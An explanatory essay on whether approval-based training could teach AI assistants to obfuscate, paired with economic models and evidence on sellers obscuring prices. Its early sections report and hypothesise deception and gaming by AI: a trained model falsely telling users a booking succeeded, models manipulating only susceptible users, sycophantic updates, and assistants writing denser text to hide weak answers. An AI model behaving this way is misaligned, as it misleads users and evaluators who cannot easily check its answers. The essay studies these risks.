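# Strategic obfuscation in AI assistants trained for user approval

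## What is obfuscation, and how are assistants trained on approval?

Obfuscation means making information harder to find, understand or check than it needs to be, whether or not anything false is said. Economists have studied it mostly in markets, where a seller can profit if buyers struggle to work out what a product costs. AI assistants raise a similar problem because developers train them partly on human approval. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they liked more common. A person who cannot tell that an answer is wrong may well approve of it. If errors are harder to spot in complicated answers, approval training could favour those answers even if no developer wants that.

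Suppose a borrower owes $10,000 on a loan at 8% interest, with three years of equal monthly payments left. Another bank offers 6% for an upfront fee of $500, and she asks an assistant whether to switch. The right answer is no, because her payments would fall from about $313 a month to $304. That saves about $329 over the three years, which is less than the $500 fee.

Two wrong answers might both tell the borrower to switch. The first gives its reason in one sentence: two percentage points on $10,000 is $200 a year, or $600 over three years, and the fee is only $500. The mistake is easy to see, because the calculation treats the debt as if it stayed at $10,000, and the borrower knows that she pays some of it off every month. The second answer makes the same mistake but runs to a page. It covers effective annual rates and the time value of money, and the $600 appears in a table as an "aggregate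 interest differential on outstanding principal". She could still find the mistake, given an evening or a friend who works in a bank. The time and skill she needs to check an answer is its checking effort, which the second answer increases for no good reason.

### Obfuscation and its neighbours

The phrase "than it needs to be" means compared with the clearest answer that has the same content. The comparison is easy for the loan answer because the one-sentence version makes the same claim. The clearest accurate answer to a question about drug interactions or a tax treaty may be long and technical, so a reader's trouble with it isn't evidence of obfuscation. Brevity can also be part of the problem. The one-sentence loan answer is short partly because it leaves out the repayment schedule that a correct calculation needs.

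Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, and a lie can be perfectly clear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on the reactions of simulated users. The model learned to tell them that it had booked their restaurant table when the booking system had returned an error. The user cannot check this claim on the spot, because only the model receives the error message, but the claim itself is easy to understand. Obfuscation, by contrast, can consist entirely of true statements. If the assistant had correctly listed all 72 monthly payments under the two loans but never added them up, the borrower would have had all the facts but not the answer.

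Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, shifts the content of an answer towards what the reader believes or hopes. An assistant flatters a borrower if it recommends switching because she sounded keen, even if its answer is only five words long.

Padding is the behaviour most similar to obfuscation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) discusses an earlier model that developers had trained using upvotes from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The model's answers became longer and worse, but the paper classes the case as non-misleading. That seems right for ordinary padding, which a reader can skim and still judge the underlying claim. But enough filler around a number will stop some people from reaching it, and the filler is then obfuscation, whatever produced it. A practical test is whether people who get the longer version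 catch fewer errors.

### What "strategic" means for a trained model

Obfuscation is strategic when it occurs because it benefits the party that does it. The benefit is profit for a firm and reward for a model in training, where reward is the number that the training procedure tries to increase. Several processes could have produced the page-long loan answer, and some require more of the model than others.

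The explanation for obfuscation that requires the fewest assumptions is that it is a side effect of training on approval. If people tend to prefer answers that look thorough, the model will write long answers to every question, including the ones it gets right. Its errors become harder to find only because anything is harder to find in a long answer.

A more specific, conditional habit would be to write dense prose when the answer is weak and plain prose when it is strong. Training could produce this if density raises approval only a little for answers that people would approve anyway, but a lot for answers that they would otherwise reject. The model would need only some internal signal that correlates with being wrong, such as low confidence. There is evidence that reward alone can produce conditional behaviour. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of users responded well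 to manipulation, and the model learned to recognise those users from context and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. That model conditioned on the type of user, so the result does not show whether models also condition on the weakness of their own answers.

The most demanding possibility is a deliberate plan, in which the model predicts that the borrower will probably miss the error in a dense answer and writes a dense answer for that reason. This is hard to establish even when researchers can read the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad and found some reasoning consistent with strategic manipulation, but reasoning distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded stood out more. A model that reasons this way could mislead people without stating any aim of doing so.

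Neither the side effect nor the conditional habit requires an intention, since training only compares scores and adjusts the model accordingly. Researchers can tell the two apart without reading the model's reasoning by comparing how dense its right and wrong answers are. If the density is a side effect, both should be equally dense. Researchers have to compare answers to the same question, because hard questions produce more errors and also need more complicated answers.

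### From ratings to behaviour

Approval training is any training that rewards a model for answers people rate well or prefer. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a base model trained on a very large body of text, train it further on examples of good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage as a loop in which developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, score them, and adjust the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely.

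Paying a person to score every response would cost too much. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The judgements are often pairwise. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* that accounts for the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

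P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers either answer, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one. The formula has no term for truth. If people choose the page-long loan answer over the one-sentence answer 73% of the time, the reward model should learn to score it about a point higher, whether they chose it because it was more accurate or because they couldn't follow it and assumed it was.

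In the last step the assistant, now called the policy, writes new answers and the reward model scores them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled four candidate responses at a time and used the selected one to update the policy. They also penalised drift from the starting model, a common precaution that limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. On the loan question, such a procedure might draw three answers in favour of switching and one against. The update would strengthen whichever answer the reward model ranked highest, along with its general style. Over thousands of prompts, the effect on the assistant's style may matter more than the effect on its advice.

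### Correctness, judgement and reward

Wen and colleagues, in setting up an experiment on this problem, separated three quantities that this procedure can easily confuse:

- **Correctness** (*R\**) is what the developer really wants. Experts working without a time limit can usually establish it, but they cost too much to consult at scale.
- **Human judgement** (*R*^human) is what one person decides in the time available. People under time pressure rely on shortcuts and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or wordy.
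- **Training reward** (*R*^train) is the cheap automatic stand-in for human judgement, usually the score from a reward model.

A person with three minutes to judge the two wrong loan answers might reject the short one and accept the long one, even though they are equally wrong. If the reward model has learned this pattern, the training reward will also be higher for the long answer.

A policy can exploit only the gap between training reward and human judgement. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising system that scored well on an automatic measure while producing summaries that people could barely read. Anyone who looks at such output will reject it. Obfuscation exploits the gap between human judgement and correctness, so having a person look at the output is no safeguard. It is also harder for a policy to learn, because only the reward model scores its answers during training, and an answer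 that wrongly earns a high reward may not convince a person. An answer will tend to do both where the reward model has learned to miss the same errors as the people whose choices it was trained on.

### Raters and users

The people whose approval is used in training may be paid raters, who usually work from written guidelines, or the assistant's own users. Han and colleagues used both, with a separate reward model for each. They trained one, for helpfulness, on pairwise choices by expert annotators, and the other on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to a chatbot reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which hearts made up 10% and trained the second model to predict the chance of getting one. They then trained versions of the assistant with fixed weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and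 a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. They warn that the heart score alone would mainly capture positive tone.

User feedback appeals to developers because, as Williams and colleagues point out, it is free, fits a company's commercial interest in satisfied users, and allows personalisation. But users usually rate a single answer, so the pairwise method does not directly apply and developers need techniques that learn from separate good and bad examples. Seeing two answers can also help a rater spot a mistake. A rater who sees "switch, you save $600" beside "stay, you save only $329" knows that at least one answer is wrong and roughly where to look. The borrower sees only one answer. She knows her own loan and it is her money, so she might read more carefully than a rater would, but she may press the thumbs-up button long before the bank's figures show her the mistake.

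Companies still use paid human judgement to build their current assistants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data in the later stages of training, and includes "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers also read some user chats, assess whether the responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. OpenAI lists human trainers and users among its data sources for GPT-5.6.

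OpenAI has given the clearest account of training on user ratings. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, and it began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI also looked at thumbs ratings from small live tests before deciding to release the update. User approval can therefore also shape an assistant by influencing which version is released, even when it isn't part of the reward.

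The public record is thinner for the models of 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can bring the whole conversation into training even if the user has opted out, but the company excludes business customers' data by default. Anthropic may also train on chats that users send in with the thumbs buttons, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that the company trains on chats with its Gemini apps. These disclosures establish that user conversations go into training, but not whether the rating itself serves as a reward or only marks a conversation as worth using. The short account of training in OpenAI's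 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for reasoning and does not mention human ratings.

User approval is only one part of what developers reward. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like the answers. When a developer can test answers automatically, as with much mathematics and code, it can reward correctness directly, and a confusing explanation does not increase the reward. The same would apply to the loan question if the developer had the correct figure. The pressure towards obfuscation, if there is any, comes from questions where the developer can score answers only by someone's opinion of them.

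### When does a higher checking cost pay?

For those questions the problem comes down to this: when does raising the checking cost raise expected approval? Let *p* be the share of questions that the assistant answers correctly. Then

expected approval = *p* × (share of right answers that people approve) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong answers that people approve).

If approving an answer means accepting it as right, the share of wrong answers approved is the evaluators' false positive rate. Making answers harder to check can raise this rate, because fewer people find the errors. It can also lower the share of right answers approved, because people may distrust what they cannot verify or dislike the work of checking. Writing every answer densely therefore increases total approval only if it gains more approvals on wrong answers than it loses on right ones. A net gain is easier for a model that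 can distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones, since it can write densely only where that helps and avoid most of the loss.

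## How can a seller gain by making its price slow to learn?

Search cost, the market counterpart of checking cost, is the time, effort or money a buyer spends to learn a seller's price or quality. Sellers as a group usually gain when search costs are high, because buyers who don't compare prices pay more. It is harder to explain why one seller would make its own price slow to learn when buyers could go to a competitor whose price is quicker to learn. Economists took about forty years to get from explaining the group's gain to explaining the single seller's choice, starting from a result about very small search costs.

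### Diamond's paradox

Suppose several shops sell the same kettle for $20, and a buyer can learn a shop's price only by visiting. A trip to another shop costs her $1 in time and bus fare. One shop can then charge $20.50, because a buyer who is already inside won't spend $1 to save 50 cents. The other shops can do the same, and once buyers expect $20.50 everywhere, a shop can charge $21. Prices stop rising only at the level a monopolist would choose, where a further increase would lose more in sales than it brought in. No shop gains by cutting its price, because buyers learn of the cut only after they arrive, so it attracts no extra visitors.

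Diamond (1971), in *A Model of Price Adjustment*, proved a version of this in which prices climb over time. Each buyer visits one store per period and has a cutoff, the highest price at which she will buy now rather than look again. The cutoff is slightly above the price she expects next time, since buying now saves her a trip. Stores price up to the cutoffs, the cutoffs rise in response, and after a finite time every store charges the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. Diamond chose many of the assumptions for mathematical convenience and warned that the exact final price depended on them. For instance, if a store's past prices affect how many people visit it, the price should settle below the monopoly price but still above cost.

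The result is called a paradox because the size of the search cost hardly matters. Ellison (2022) points out in *Consumer Search*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that the model implies prices jump from cost to the monopoly level as soon as search costs rise above zero. In the model, every shop also charges the same price, whereas real shops often charge different prices for identical goods.

### Buyers who search for free

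Stahl (1989), in *Oligopolistic Pricing with Sequential Consumer Search*, dealt with both problems by adding some buyers who can search for free, perhaps because they enjoy shopping or know the market from their work. No single price can then last. If all shops charge the same price above cost, one of them can undercut the rest by a penny and win every free searcher. If they all charge exactly cost, one of them can charge a little more and still sell to the people who happened to visit it first. The shops therefore choose prices at random from a range. A low price gives a shop a good chance of winning the free searchers, while a high price earns more from everyone else.

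In a simple example, two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, to 100 buyers who each want one unit and would pay up to $100. Twenty buyers can learn both prices for free. The other 80 visit one seller at random, 40 to each, and would have to spend $5 worth of time to learn the second price. In equilibrium, these 80 buy from the first seller they visit.

Call the highest price in the range *p̄*. A seller charging *p̄* never wins the free searchers and earns 40 × *p̄*. At a lower price *p* it also wins the 20 free searchers if its rival turns out to be dearer. Sellers will choose at random between the two prices only if both earn the same:

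*p* × [40 + 20 × (1 − *F*(*p*))] = 40 × *p̄*

Here *F*(*p*) is the probability that the rival charges less than *p*. Solving the equation gives *F*(*p*) = 3 − 2*p̄*/*p*. Prices therefore run from two-thirds of *p̄* to *p̄* and average 2*p̄* × ln 1.5, or about 0.811*p̄*.

The search cost determines *p̄*. A buyer who hears the highest price expects to save *p̄* − 0.811*p̄*, or 0.189*p̄*, by visiting the other seller. This saving must equal the $5 search cost, because she would leave if it were larger and the seller could charge more if it were smaller. The highest price is therefore about $26.4 and the average about $21.4. If a second search cost $1 instead of $5, the average would fall to about $4.3. As Stahl found, prices now rise smoothly with the search cost, from the sellers' own cost to the monopoly level.

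Stahl also found, more surprisingly, that prices move closer to the monopoly level as the number of stores grows. A store with many rivals has little chance of being the cheapest, so it has less reason to cut its price to attract the free searchers and concentrates on the buyers who will visit only one store.

### Why would one seller add to the delay?

Both sellers in this example would like search to take longer. Each earns about $1,058, and would earn twice that if a second search cost $10. But this shared interest doesn't explain what either would do alone, and if they could agree to be slow, they could presumably agree to charge $100 instead.

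A seller in Stahl's model gains nothing by adding delay on its own. The buyer discovers the delay only after she arrives, and she has already spent the time when she hears the price. Learning the other seller's price will still cost her $5, so the delay makes her no more likely to buy.

*A search cost model of obfuscation* (Ellison and Wolitzky, 2012) found two ways a delay at one seller can discourage a customer from visiting the next. In the model, each seller chooses a price and a delay at the same time. Learning a seller's price takes time τ + *t*, where τ is unavoidable, such as the drive to the shop, and *t* is whatever the seller adds. The added time could come from a series of web pages before the final price, a salesperson who talks for half an hour before quoting, or a bank's fee schedule that takes an evening to read. It could also be time spent learning about quality. A mattress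 shop may put the price on the label, but the customer still has to work out which model she saw elsewhere under another name.

Buyers cannot see a seller's delay before they visit, though they know what to expect on average. In the basic version of the model, delay costs the seller nothing. Ellison and Wolitzky think this is natural when obfuscation consists of failing to help, as when a bank doesn't post its fees prominently.

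The first mechanism depends on shopping becoming more tiring the longer it lasts. In most earlier models, every hour of search is equally burdensome. Ellison and Wolitzky assume instead that each additional minute is a little worse than the one before, so the total burden *g*(*t*) is a convex function of time. Their main justification is that shopping uses up leisure, which becomes more valuable as less of it is left. A referee suggested another, that people who have already spent a lot of time on a purchase may dislike spending more. In either case, a buyer who has spent two hours at the first shop will find the second more of a burden than if she had spent ten minutes there. But if buyers get better at searching with practice, a long first visit could make the second one easier, and the seller would have to keep the first visit short to discourage the second.

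### The double deviation

In the earlier case where the two sellers charge at most $26.4, a seller that charged $27.4 would sell nothing. A buyer who heard this price could expect to save about $6 by visiting the other seller, at a cost of $5, so she would leave, and she would always find a lower price there. This is why the highest price stayed at $26.4 when sellers could change only their prices.

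Now suppose the seller raises its price by the same dollar and also makes the buyer wait long enough that a second visit would feel like slightly more than $6 worth of effort. She stays and pays $27.4. The seller earns an extra dollar from each of its 40 visitors and loses no free searchers, because it wasn't selling to any at the highest price. Ellison and Wolitzky call this a double deviation because the seller changes its price and its delay together, and neither change alone would raise its profit.

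The same move is available at $27.4, $50 and $99. Whenever the highest price is below $100, some seller has a reason to raise its price slightly and make it slightly slower to learn. In the only stable outcome, therefore, the range of prices reaches the monopoly level. Prices creep upward as in Diamond's model, except that each step now needs some extra delay to keep the buyer in the shop.

For *N* sellers and a share μ of free searchers, the resulting distribution is

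*F*(*p*) = 1 − [((1 − μ) / (*N*μ)) × (*R*(*p*ₘ) / *R*(*p*) − 1)]^(1/(*N* − 1))

where *R*(*p*) is the revenue from one buyer at price *p*, and *p*ₘ is the monopoly price. In the example *N* is 2, μ is 0.2, *R*(*p*) is simply *p* and *p*ₘ is $100, so *F*(*p*) = 3 − 200/*p*. This is the earlier formula with $100 in place of *p̄*. The average price is 200 × ln 1.5, or about $81.1. A buyer who hears a price of $100 can expect to save about $18.9 by searching again, and so the second search must cost her at least that much.

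| | Without obfuscation | With obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price | $26.4 | $100 |
| Lowest price | $17.6 | $66.7 |
| Average price | $21.4 | $81.1 |
| Average price that free searchers pay | $20.0 | $75.6 |
| Cost of a second search | $5 | at least $18.9 |
| Revenue of each seller | $1,058 | $4,000 |

The free searchers never wait, but they pay nearly four times as much because sellers who can keep their other customers at high prices compete less for the free searchers. A seller that added no delay would also benefit, because its customers would still expect a slow visit at the other shop.

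Delay also has an upper limit. The 80 buyers with search costs expect to pay $81.1 for something they value at $100, so they will stay at home if the first visit costs them more than $18.9. The first search must therefore cost at most $18.9 and the second at least $18.9. Both conditions can hold only because each extra minute of shopping is more burdensome than the last. How much the buyers have left depends on how steeply that burden rises. If the total burden grew with the square of the time spent, and both sellers added the same delay, visits would have to take about 1.9 times as long as before. A buyer's net gain from the purchase would fall from about $77 to at most $13. If the burden of each extra minute rose only very slightly, the first visit would cost almost as much as the second, and the buyer would be left with close to nothing.

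Perhaps the model's most surprising feature is that a long wait at one shop needs to add only slightly to the burden of the next visit. Even if it adds only a few cents, the seller can raise its price by a few cents, which is enough to rule out any highest price below $100. Most of the $18.9 comes from the delay that buyers expect at the other seller, so when the whole market is slow, each seller's own delay needs to add only a little.

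### Faster search, more searchers and more sellers

The unavoidable time τ does not appear in the price formula. If a comparison website or a faster connection reduces τ, sellers add delay to offset the reduction, and prices don't change. In the example, cutting the unavoidable cost of a second search from $5 to $1 would reduce the average price from $21.4 to $4.3 if sellers could not obfuscate. If they can, it stays at $81.1. Buyers may still save some time, because Ellison and Wolitzky show that the range of possible outcomes for buyers improves when τ falls. Their argument requires only that τ is low enough for buyers to make a first visit.

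Free searchers bring prices down, but they also give sellers more reason to obfuscate. If half of the buyers searched for free, the average price would be about $54.9, and a buyer facing a price of $100 would gain $45.1 on average from a second visit. Sellers would have to make that visit cost her at least that much. Adding sellers has the opposite effect once there are enough of them. With ten sellers and the original 20 free searchers, the average price would be about $87.9, so a second search would have to cost only $12.1. Sellers would obfuscate less because they would have fewer bargains to hide.

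In the basic version of the model, a seller can keep a buyer waiting indefinitely without losing her, which is unrealistic. Ellison and Wolitzky point out that a bank could save money and lengthen the wait by cutting its telephone staff to one person, but it would not do so because callers would hang up. An earlier version of their paper let buyers give up before hearing a price, and many of the conclusions still held under some conditions.

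Delay may also cost the seller money, for example if a complicated fee schedule leads to more calls from confused customers. Sellers then obfuscate no more than they need to. Those with the lowest prices don't do it at all, since their buyers have little reason to leave, and the seller with the highest price does it the most. The pattern in between can be irregular, so a regulator could not assume that a more expensive seller always obfuscates more than a cheaper one. In a numerical example with four sellers, some with fairly high prices add no delay and let their visitors go on to a second shop.

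### A slow first visit as a bad sign

The second mechanism requires only that buyers don't know how long it normally takes to get a price, so it can work even if shopping doesn't become more tiring. A homeowner who spends an afternoon discussing a new kitchen with one contractor may conclude that any other would take as long, and so accept the first quote. The contractor can encourage this belief by taking longer than the quote requires.

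Economists call this signal jamming, because the seller distorts the evidence from which the buyer learns. The homeowner in the model knows that contractors stretch out the visit, and she allows for it when she estimates how long the next one would take. But a contractor who stopped stretching out visits would be worse off, because the homeowner would still make the same allowance, conclude that quotes are quick to get, and get another. All the contractors therefore keep wasting time even though nobody is deceived.

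Sellers in this version also add more delay than they need to. Like buyers, they do not know how long a visit would take without obfuscation, so they must add enough delay to prevent a second search even if that time turns out to be very short. Ellison and Wolitzky call this excess obfuscation. It can make visits so unpleasant that buyers would stay at home if prices were also at the monopoly level, so the highest price may have to be lower. Buyers are still worse off, because the extra delay hurts them more than the lower price helps. The double deviation also works less well here, because a buyer who hears an unexpectedly high price may suspect that the seller has been stalling and conclude that other visits would be quick.

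### When there is only one seller

A monopolist has no reason to obfuscate in any version of the model. Delay helps a seller only by stopping a buyer from getting another quote, and a monopolist's buyer has nowhere else to get one. Delay would only make the visit less worthwhile, and some buyers might not come. Ellison and Wolitzky conclude that obfuscation is a consequence of competition, which makes the result hard to apply to an assistant whose user sees only one answer.

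The result depends on the monopolist having a single product. *Ordered Consumer Search* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a simple version of a model by Petrikaite in which one seller offers two products and buyers must inspect each to find out how much they like it. The seller can earn more by displaying one product prominently at a high price and making the other cheaper but hard to inspect. Only buyers who don't like the first product enough will go to the trouble of inspecting the second. If buyers' valuations of each product are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the best single price for both is about $57.7. With obfuscation, the seller charges $62.5 for the prominent product and $50 for the obscure one, and its revenue per buyer rises from about $38.5 to $39.1. The gain is small, but it shows that a seller's cheaper product can compete with its more expensive one, and that obfuscation can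 reduce this competition too.

### What if buyers can see the delay coming?

Ellison and Wolitzky assume that buyers discover a delay only after they arrive. Buyers often know beforehand, because a shop is out of town or an insurer is missing from the comparison sites. *Ordered search and equilibrium obfuscation* (Wilson, 2010) shows that the slow seller can profit even then, because buyers visit the quick seller first.

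In Wilson's model, two sellers first choose how long their prices take to find. Everyone sees these choices, and then the sellers set their prices. If both prices can be found instantly, competition drives them down to cost and neither seller makes a profit. If one seller makes its price slow to find, every buyer who minds searching goes to its rival first and is reluctant to look further. The rival can charge these buyers a high price, so it has less reason to cut that price for buyers who don't mind searching. The slower seller can then undercut the rival and win the buyers who don't mind searching at a price well above cost.

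With the same 100 buyers as before, the slow seller must make buyers spend at least $10.7 to learn its price. The quick seller then charges $97.9 on average and earns $8,000, while the slow one charges $89.3 and earns $1,600. If both were quick, the slow seller would earn nothing. The quick seller gains even more from the arrangement, so it has no reason to help buyers find the slow one.

Wilson suggests that Direct Line, a British car insurer, may be an example. It withdrew from all price comparison sites and advertised this heavily, while presenting itself as a cheap insurer. The advertising matters because the slow seller must be able to commit to its delay before its rival sets prices. If the two sellers chose prices and delays at the same time, the rival could not respond by raising its prices, and an outcome with no obfuscation would again be possible.

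In Wilson's model, the seller whose price takes longer to learn charges less, whereas Ellison and Wolitzky generally associate delay with high prices. Wilson agrees with Ellison and Wolitzky that one difference between the models is what the buyer knows before the first visit. In Carlin's model, one seller's complex pricing discourages buyers throughout the market from comparing prices.

All these models assume that costly search helps sellers charge more, but there are exceptions. Heinsalu (2020), in *Greater search cost reduces prices*, considers two sellers whose products suit different people. A buyer who incurs the cost of visiting the second seller must expect to like its product a lot, so the seller can charge her a bit more than she expected without losing her. When search costs rise, fewer such buyers arrive and prices fall. *A Note on Costly Sequential Search and Oligopoly Pricing*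 finds another exception in Stahl's own model. If even the first price is costly to learn, there can be an equilibrium in which some buyers don't search at all, and in that equilibrium the average price rises as search costs fall. We therefore need evidence to tell whether delay raises prices in a real market.

### The evidence from Pricewatch

The best-known evidence predates the formal models and helped prompt them. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied small retailers that sold computer parts through Pricewatch, a website that listed offers from lowest to highest price. They collected the lowest prices for four types of memory module every hour from May 2000 to May 2001. A retailer with two websites also gave them its sales and wholesale costs. On each site, this retailer sold low-, medium- and high-quality versions of every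 type, and it used the cheap, low-quality version to compete for a place near the top of the list.

Price search worked extremely well for the cheapest modules. Their estimated price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price, ranged from −17 to −33 across the four types. For one common type, dropping from first to seventh place on the list cut a site's sales of the cheap version by 83%. The usual rule for a single product sets the markup, as a share of the price, at one divided by the size of the elasticity. Using this rule, Ellison and Ellison calculated that the markup should be only 3% to 6%, but the retailer's actual average was about 12%.

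The retailer made almost none of this on the cheap modules, which it sold for between 3% below cost and 4% above cost. The medium version earned 16% to 20% and the high-quality version 24% to 27%. The cheap module brought customers to the site, where the retailer tried to sell them something better. Ranking near the top of the list for cheap modules also increased sales of the better ones, even though the list did not show the better modules' prices.

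Search costs are one possible reason why competition didn't remove these margins. The other is that a price cut attracts the customers who are least likely to upgrade, which gives retailers less reason to fight for first place. When one of the retailer's sites was first on a list for the larger modules, 63% of the modules it sold were the cheap version, compared with 35% when it was tenth. Ellison and Ellison estimated that this effect alone should multiply the normal markup by between 1.7 and 3.5. That would give markups of 8% to 13%, compared with the 8% to 16% they observed. Most of the gap between 12% and the predicted 3% to 6% could therefore arise even if every buyer correctly worked out every price, so the gap doesn't measure how much retailers gained from slow or confusing prices.

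They have separate evidence that buyers did not know every price. Customers were more likely to buy high-quality modules from whichever of the retailer's two sites ranked higher for cheap ones. The sites sold identical products, so a customer who knew all the prices should not have cared about that rank, yet it influenced them about as much as the price of the module they were buying. People seem to have used the list to choose a few sites and then looked no further. This shows that search was incomplete, as the models assume, but not how much of the problem the retailers had caused, since nobody could observe how the same customers would have searched without the obfuscation.

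The history of shipping fees gives the clearest sign that sellers responded to easier search. Pricewatch at first sorted its lists by item price alone. It became fairly common for retailers to list a memory module at $1 and reveal a $40 charge for shipping and handling at the checkout. Pricewatch then required every retailer to offer ground delivery for no more than $11 on memory modules, and added a column for shipping charges. Many retailers began to charge exactly $11. Others left the column blank or gave a range, and one explained on its site that orders with standard shipping had lower priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Later Pricewatch required retailers to supply their shipping charges and sorted the lists by total price. This appeared to work for ground delivery, but anyone who wanted faster service still had to search the retailers' sites one by one.

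Some retailers also made the advertised price hard to find on their own sites or honoured it only by telephone, and Pricewatch responded with a button meant to lead straight to the product. Cheap modules often came without a warranty and with a 20% charge for returns. One site preselected several upgrades, so a customer who wanted only the basic module had to read through the options and remove them. Rival technology did no better when Ellison and Ellison looked for a module on Yahoo's shopping search in 2001. The five lowest prices came from merchants whose pages had led the software to read the price as zero.

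This back-and-forth fits the prediction that sellers will obfuscate more when search gets easier, but it hardly fits the extreme version in which prices don't move at all. Ellison and Wolitzky say as much, and suggest that effective obfuscation takes ingenuity and may be expensive. The cheapest modules did sell at close to cost. But if a retailer tried to be straightforward and advertised a decent module on reasonable terms at a fair price, dozens of cheaper-looking offers would appear above it on the list.

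## What happens when some buyers cannot work out the price?

In the models of slow search, a buyer who takes the time to learn a price knows exactly what she will pay. But many real prices are hard to understand even when they are fully disclosed. A mortgage offer may list an interest rate, an arrangement fee and a charge for early repayment, and a borrower who reads all of it may still not know whether another bank is cheaper. Her position is much like that of the borrower who received the page-long answer about a loan.

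### Why the expensive seller wants confusion

*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models why financial firms charge different prices for identical products, and why those prices stay above cost even when many firms compete. In the model, each firm chooses a price and how complicated to make it. Some buyers understand the prices and buy from the cheapest firm, while the rest choose a firm at random. The size of each group depends on the complexity of all the prices together, so a firm that complicates its own price makes the whole market harder to understand.

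*A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2018) solves a version in which each price is either simple or complicated. Suppose again that two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, and that 100 buyers would each pay up to $100 for it. If both prices are simple, every buyer finds the cheaper one. If one price is complicated, 40 buyers are confused, and if both are, 80 are.

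A seller that complicates its price therefore confuses 40 more buyers, and half of them buy from it. All 40 would otherwise have bought from the cheaper seller, so the cheaper seller loses 20 sales by complicating its price and the more expensive seller gains 20. Only the more expensive seller has a reason to do it.

Simple prices at cost cannot last. If both sellers charged almost nothing, either could switch to a complicated price of $100, sell to 20 confused buyers and earn $2,000. A shared high price cannot last either, because one seller would undercut it, so the sellers choose their prices at random, as in Stahl's model. They charge between $33.33 and $100, using simple prices below $75 and complicated ones above, each half the time. A seller charging $33.33 gets 90 customers on average and one charging $100 gets 30, so both earn $3,000. Buyers pay $60 on average, whereas competition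 would push the price down to zero if sellers could not complicate it.

### Do more sellers help?

Carlin found that firms respond to more competition by adding complexity. As in Stahl's model, a seller with many rivals relies more on the buyers who don't compare prices. In the example with *N* sellers, each seller complicates its price with probability *N*^(−1/(*N*−1)), which rises from 50% with two sellers to 63% with four and 77% with ten.

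Chioveanu showed that the effect on what buyers pay depends on how confusion builds up. Suppose that 80 buyers are confused when every price is complicated, however many sellers there are. When only *k* of the *N* prices are complicated, the number of confused buyers is

80 × ((β − 1)^*k* − 1) / ((β − 1)^*N* − 1)

Each extra complicated price confuses fewer people than the one before if β is below 2, and more if β is above 2. Carlin assumed that β is 2, so each complicated price confuses the same number of extra people and the formula becomes 80 × *k*/*N*. The table gives the average price buyers pay, with the share of prices that are complicated in brackets.

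| Number of sellers | Each complicated price confuses fewer people than the last (β = 1.5) | Each confuses the same number (β = 2) | Each confuses more people than the last (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $71.1 (67%) | $60.0 (50%) | $44.4 (33%) |
| 4 | $75.5 (77%) | $57.8 (63%) | $27.8 (46%) |
| 10 | $79.8 (87%) | $63.7 (77%) | $12.7 (63%) |

A value of β below 2 could describe buyers who learn as they go, so that working through one bank's jargon makes the next bank's easier. A value above 2 could describe overload, where buyers cope with a few complicated offers and then give up. Perhaps surprisingly, the learners pay more in every row, and their prices rise as sellers enter.

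The reason is how much one seller can achieve by being clear. Suppose that all ten sellers have complicated prices and one switches to a simple price. With overloaded buyers (β = 3), the number who are confused falls from 80 to 40, so the clear seller can compete for the 60 people who understand the market. With β = 2, the number falls only from 80 to 72. With buyers who learn (β = 1.5), it falls by less than one, and the seller gains almost nothing. So clear pricing pays well only where it greatly increases the number of people who understand the market as a whole. A burden that grows increasingly steeply helped Ellison and Wolitzky's sellers, but here it protects buyers once there are enough sellers.

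The table also shows that complexity is a poor guide to the harm. In the last column, complicated prices become almost twice as common as the number of sellers grows from two to ten, while the average price falls by more than two-thirds. Complexity is also a poor guide when buyers become better informed. If two complicated prices confused 40 people instead of 80 in the original example, the average price would halve to $30, but the sellers would still complicate half their prices. Chioveanu concludes that a financial literacy programme could help buyers a lot without making the market look any more transparent.

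Both models assume that confused buyers never take a complicated price as a warning, even though complicated prices are always higher. Chioveanu defends this assumption by arguing that people take out only a few mortgages in a lifetime, so they have little chance to learn the pattern.

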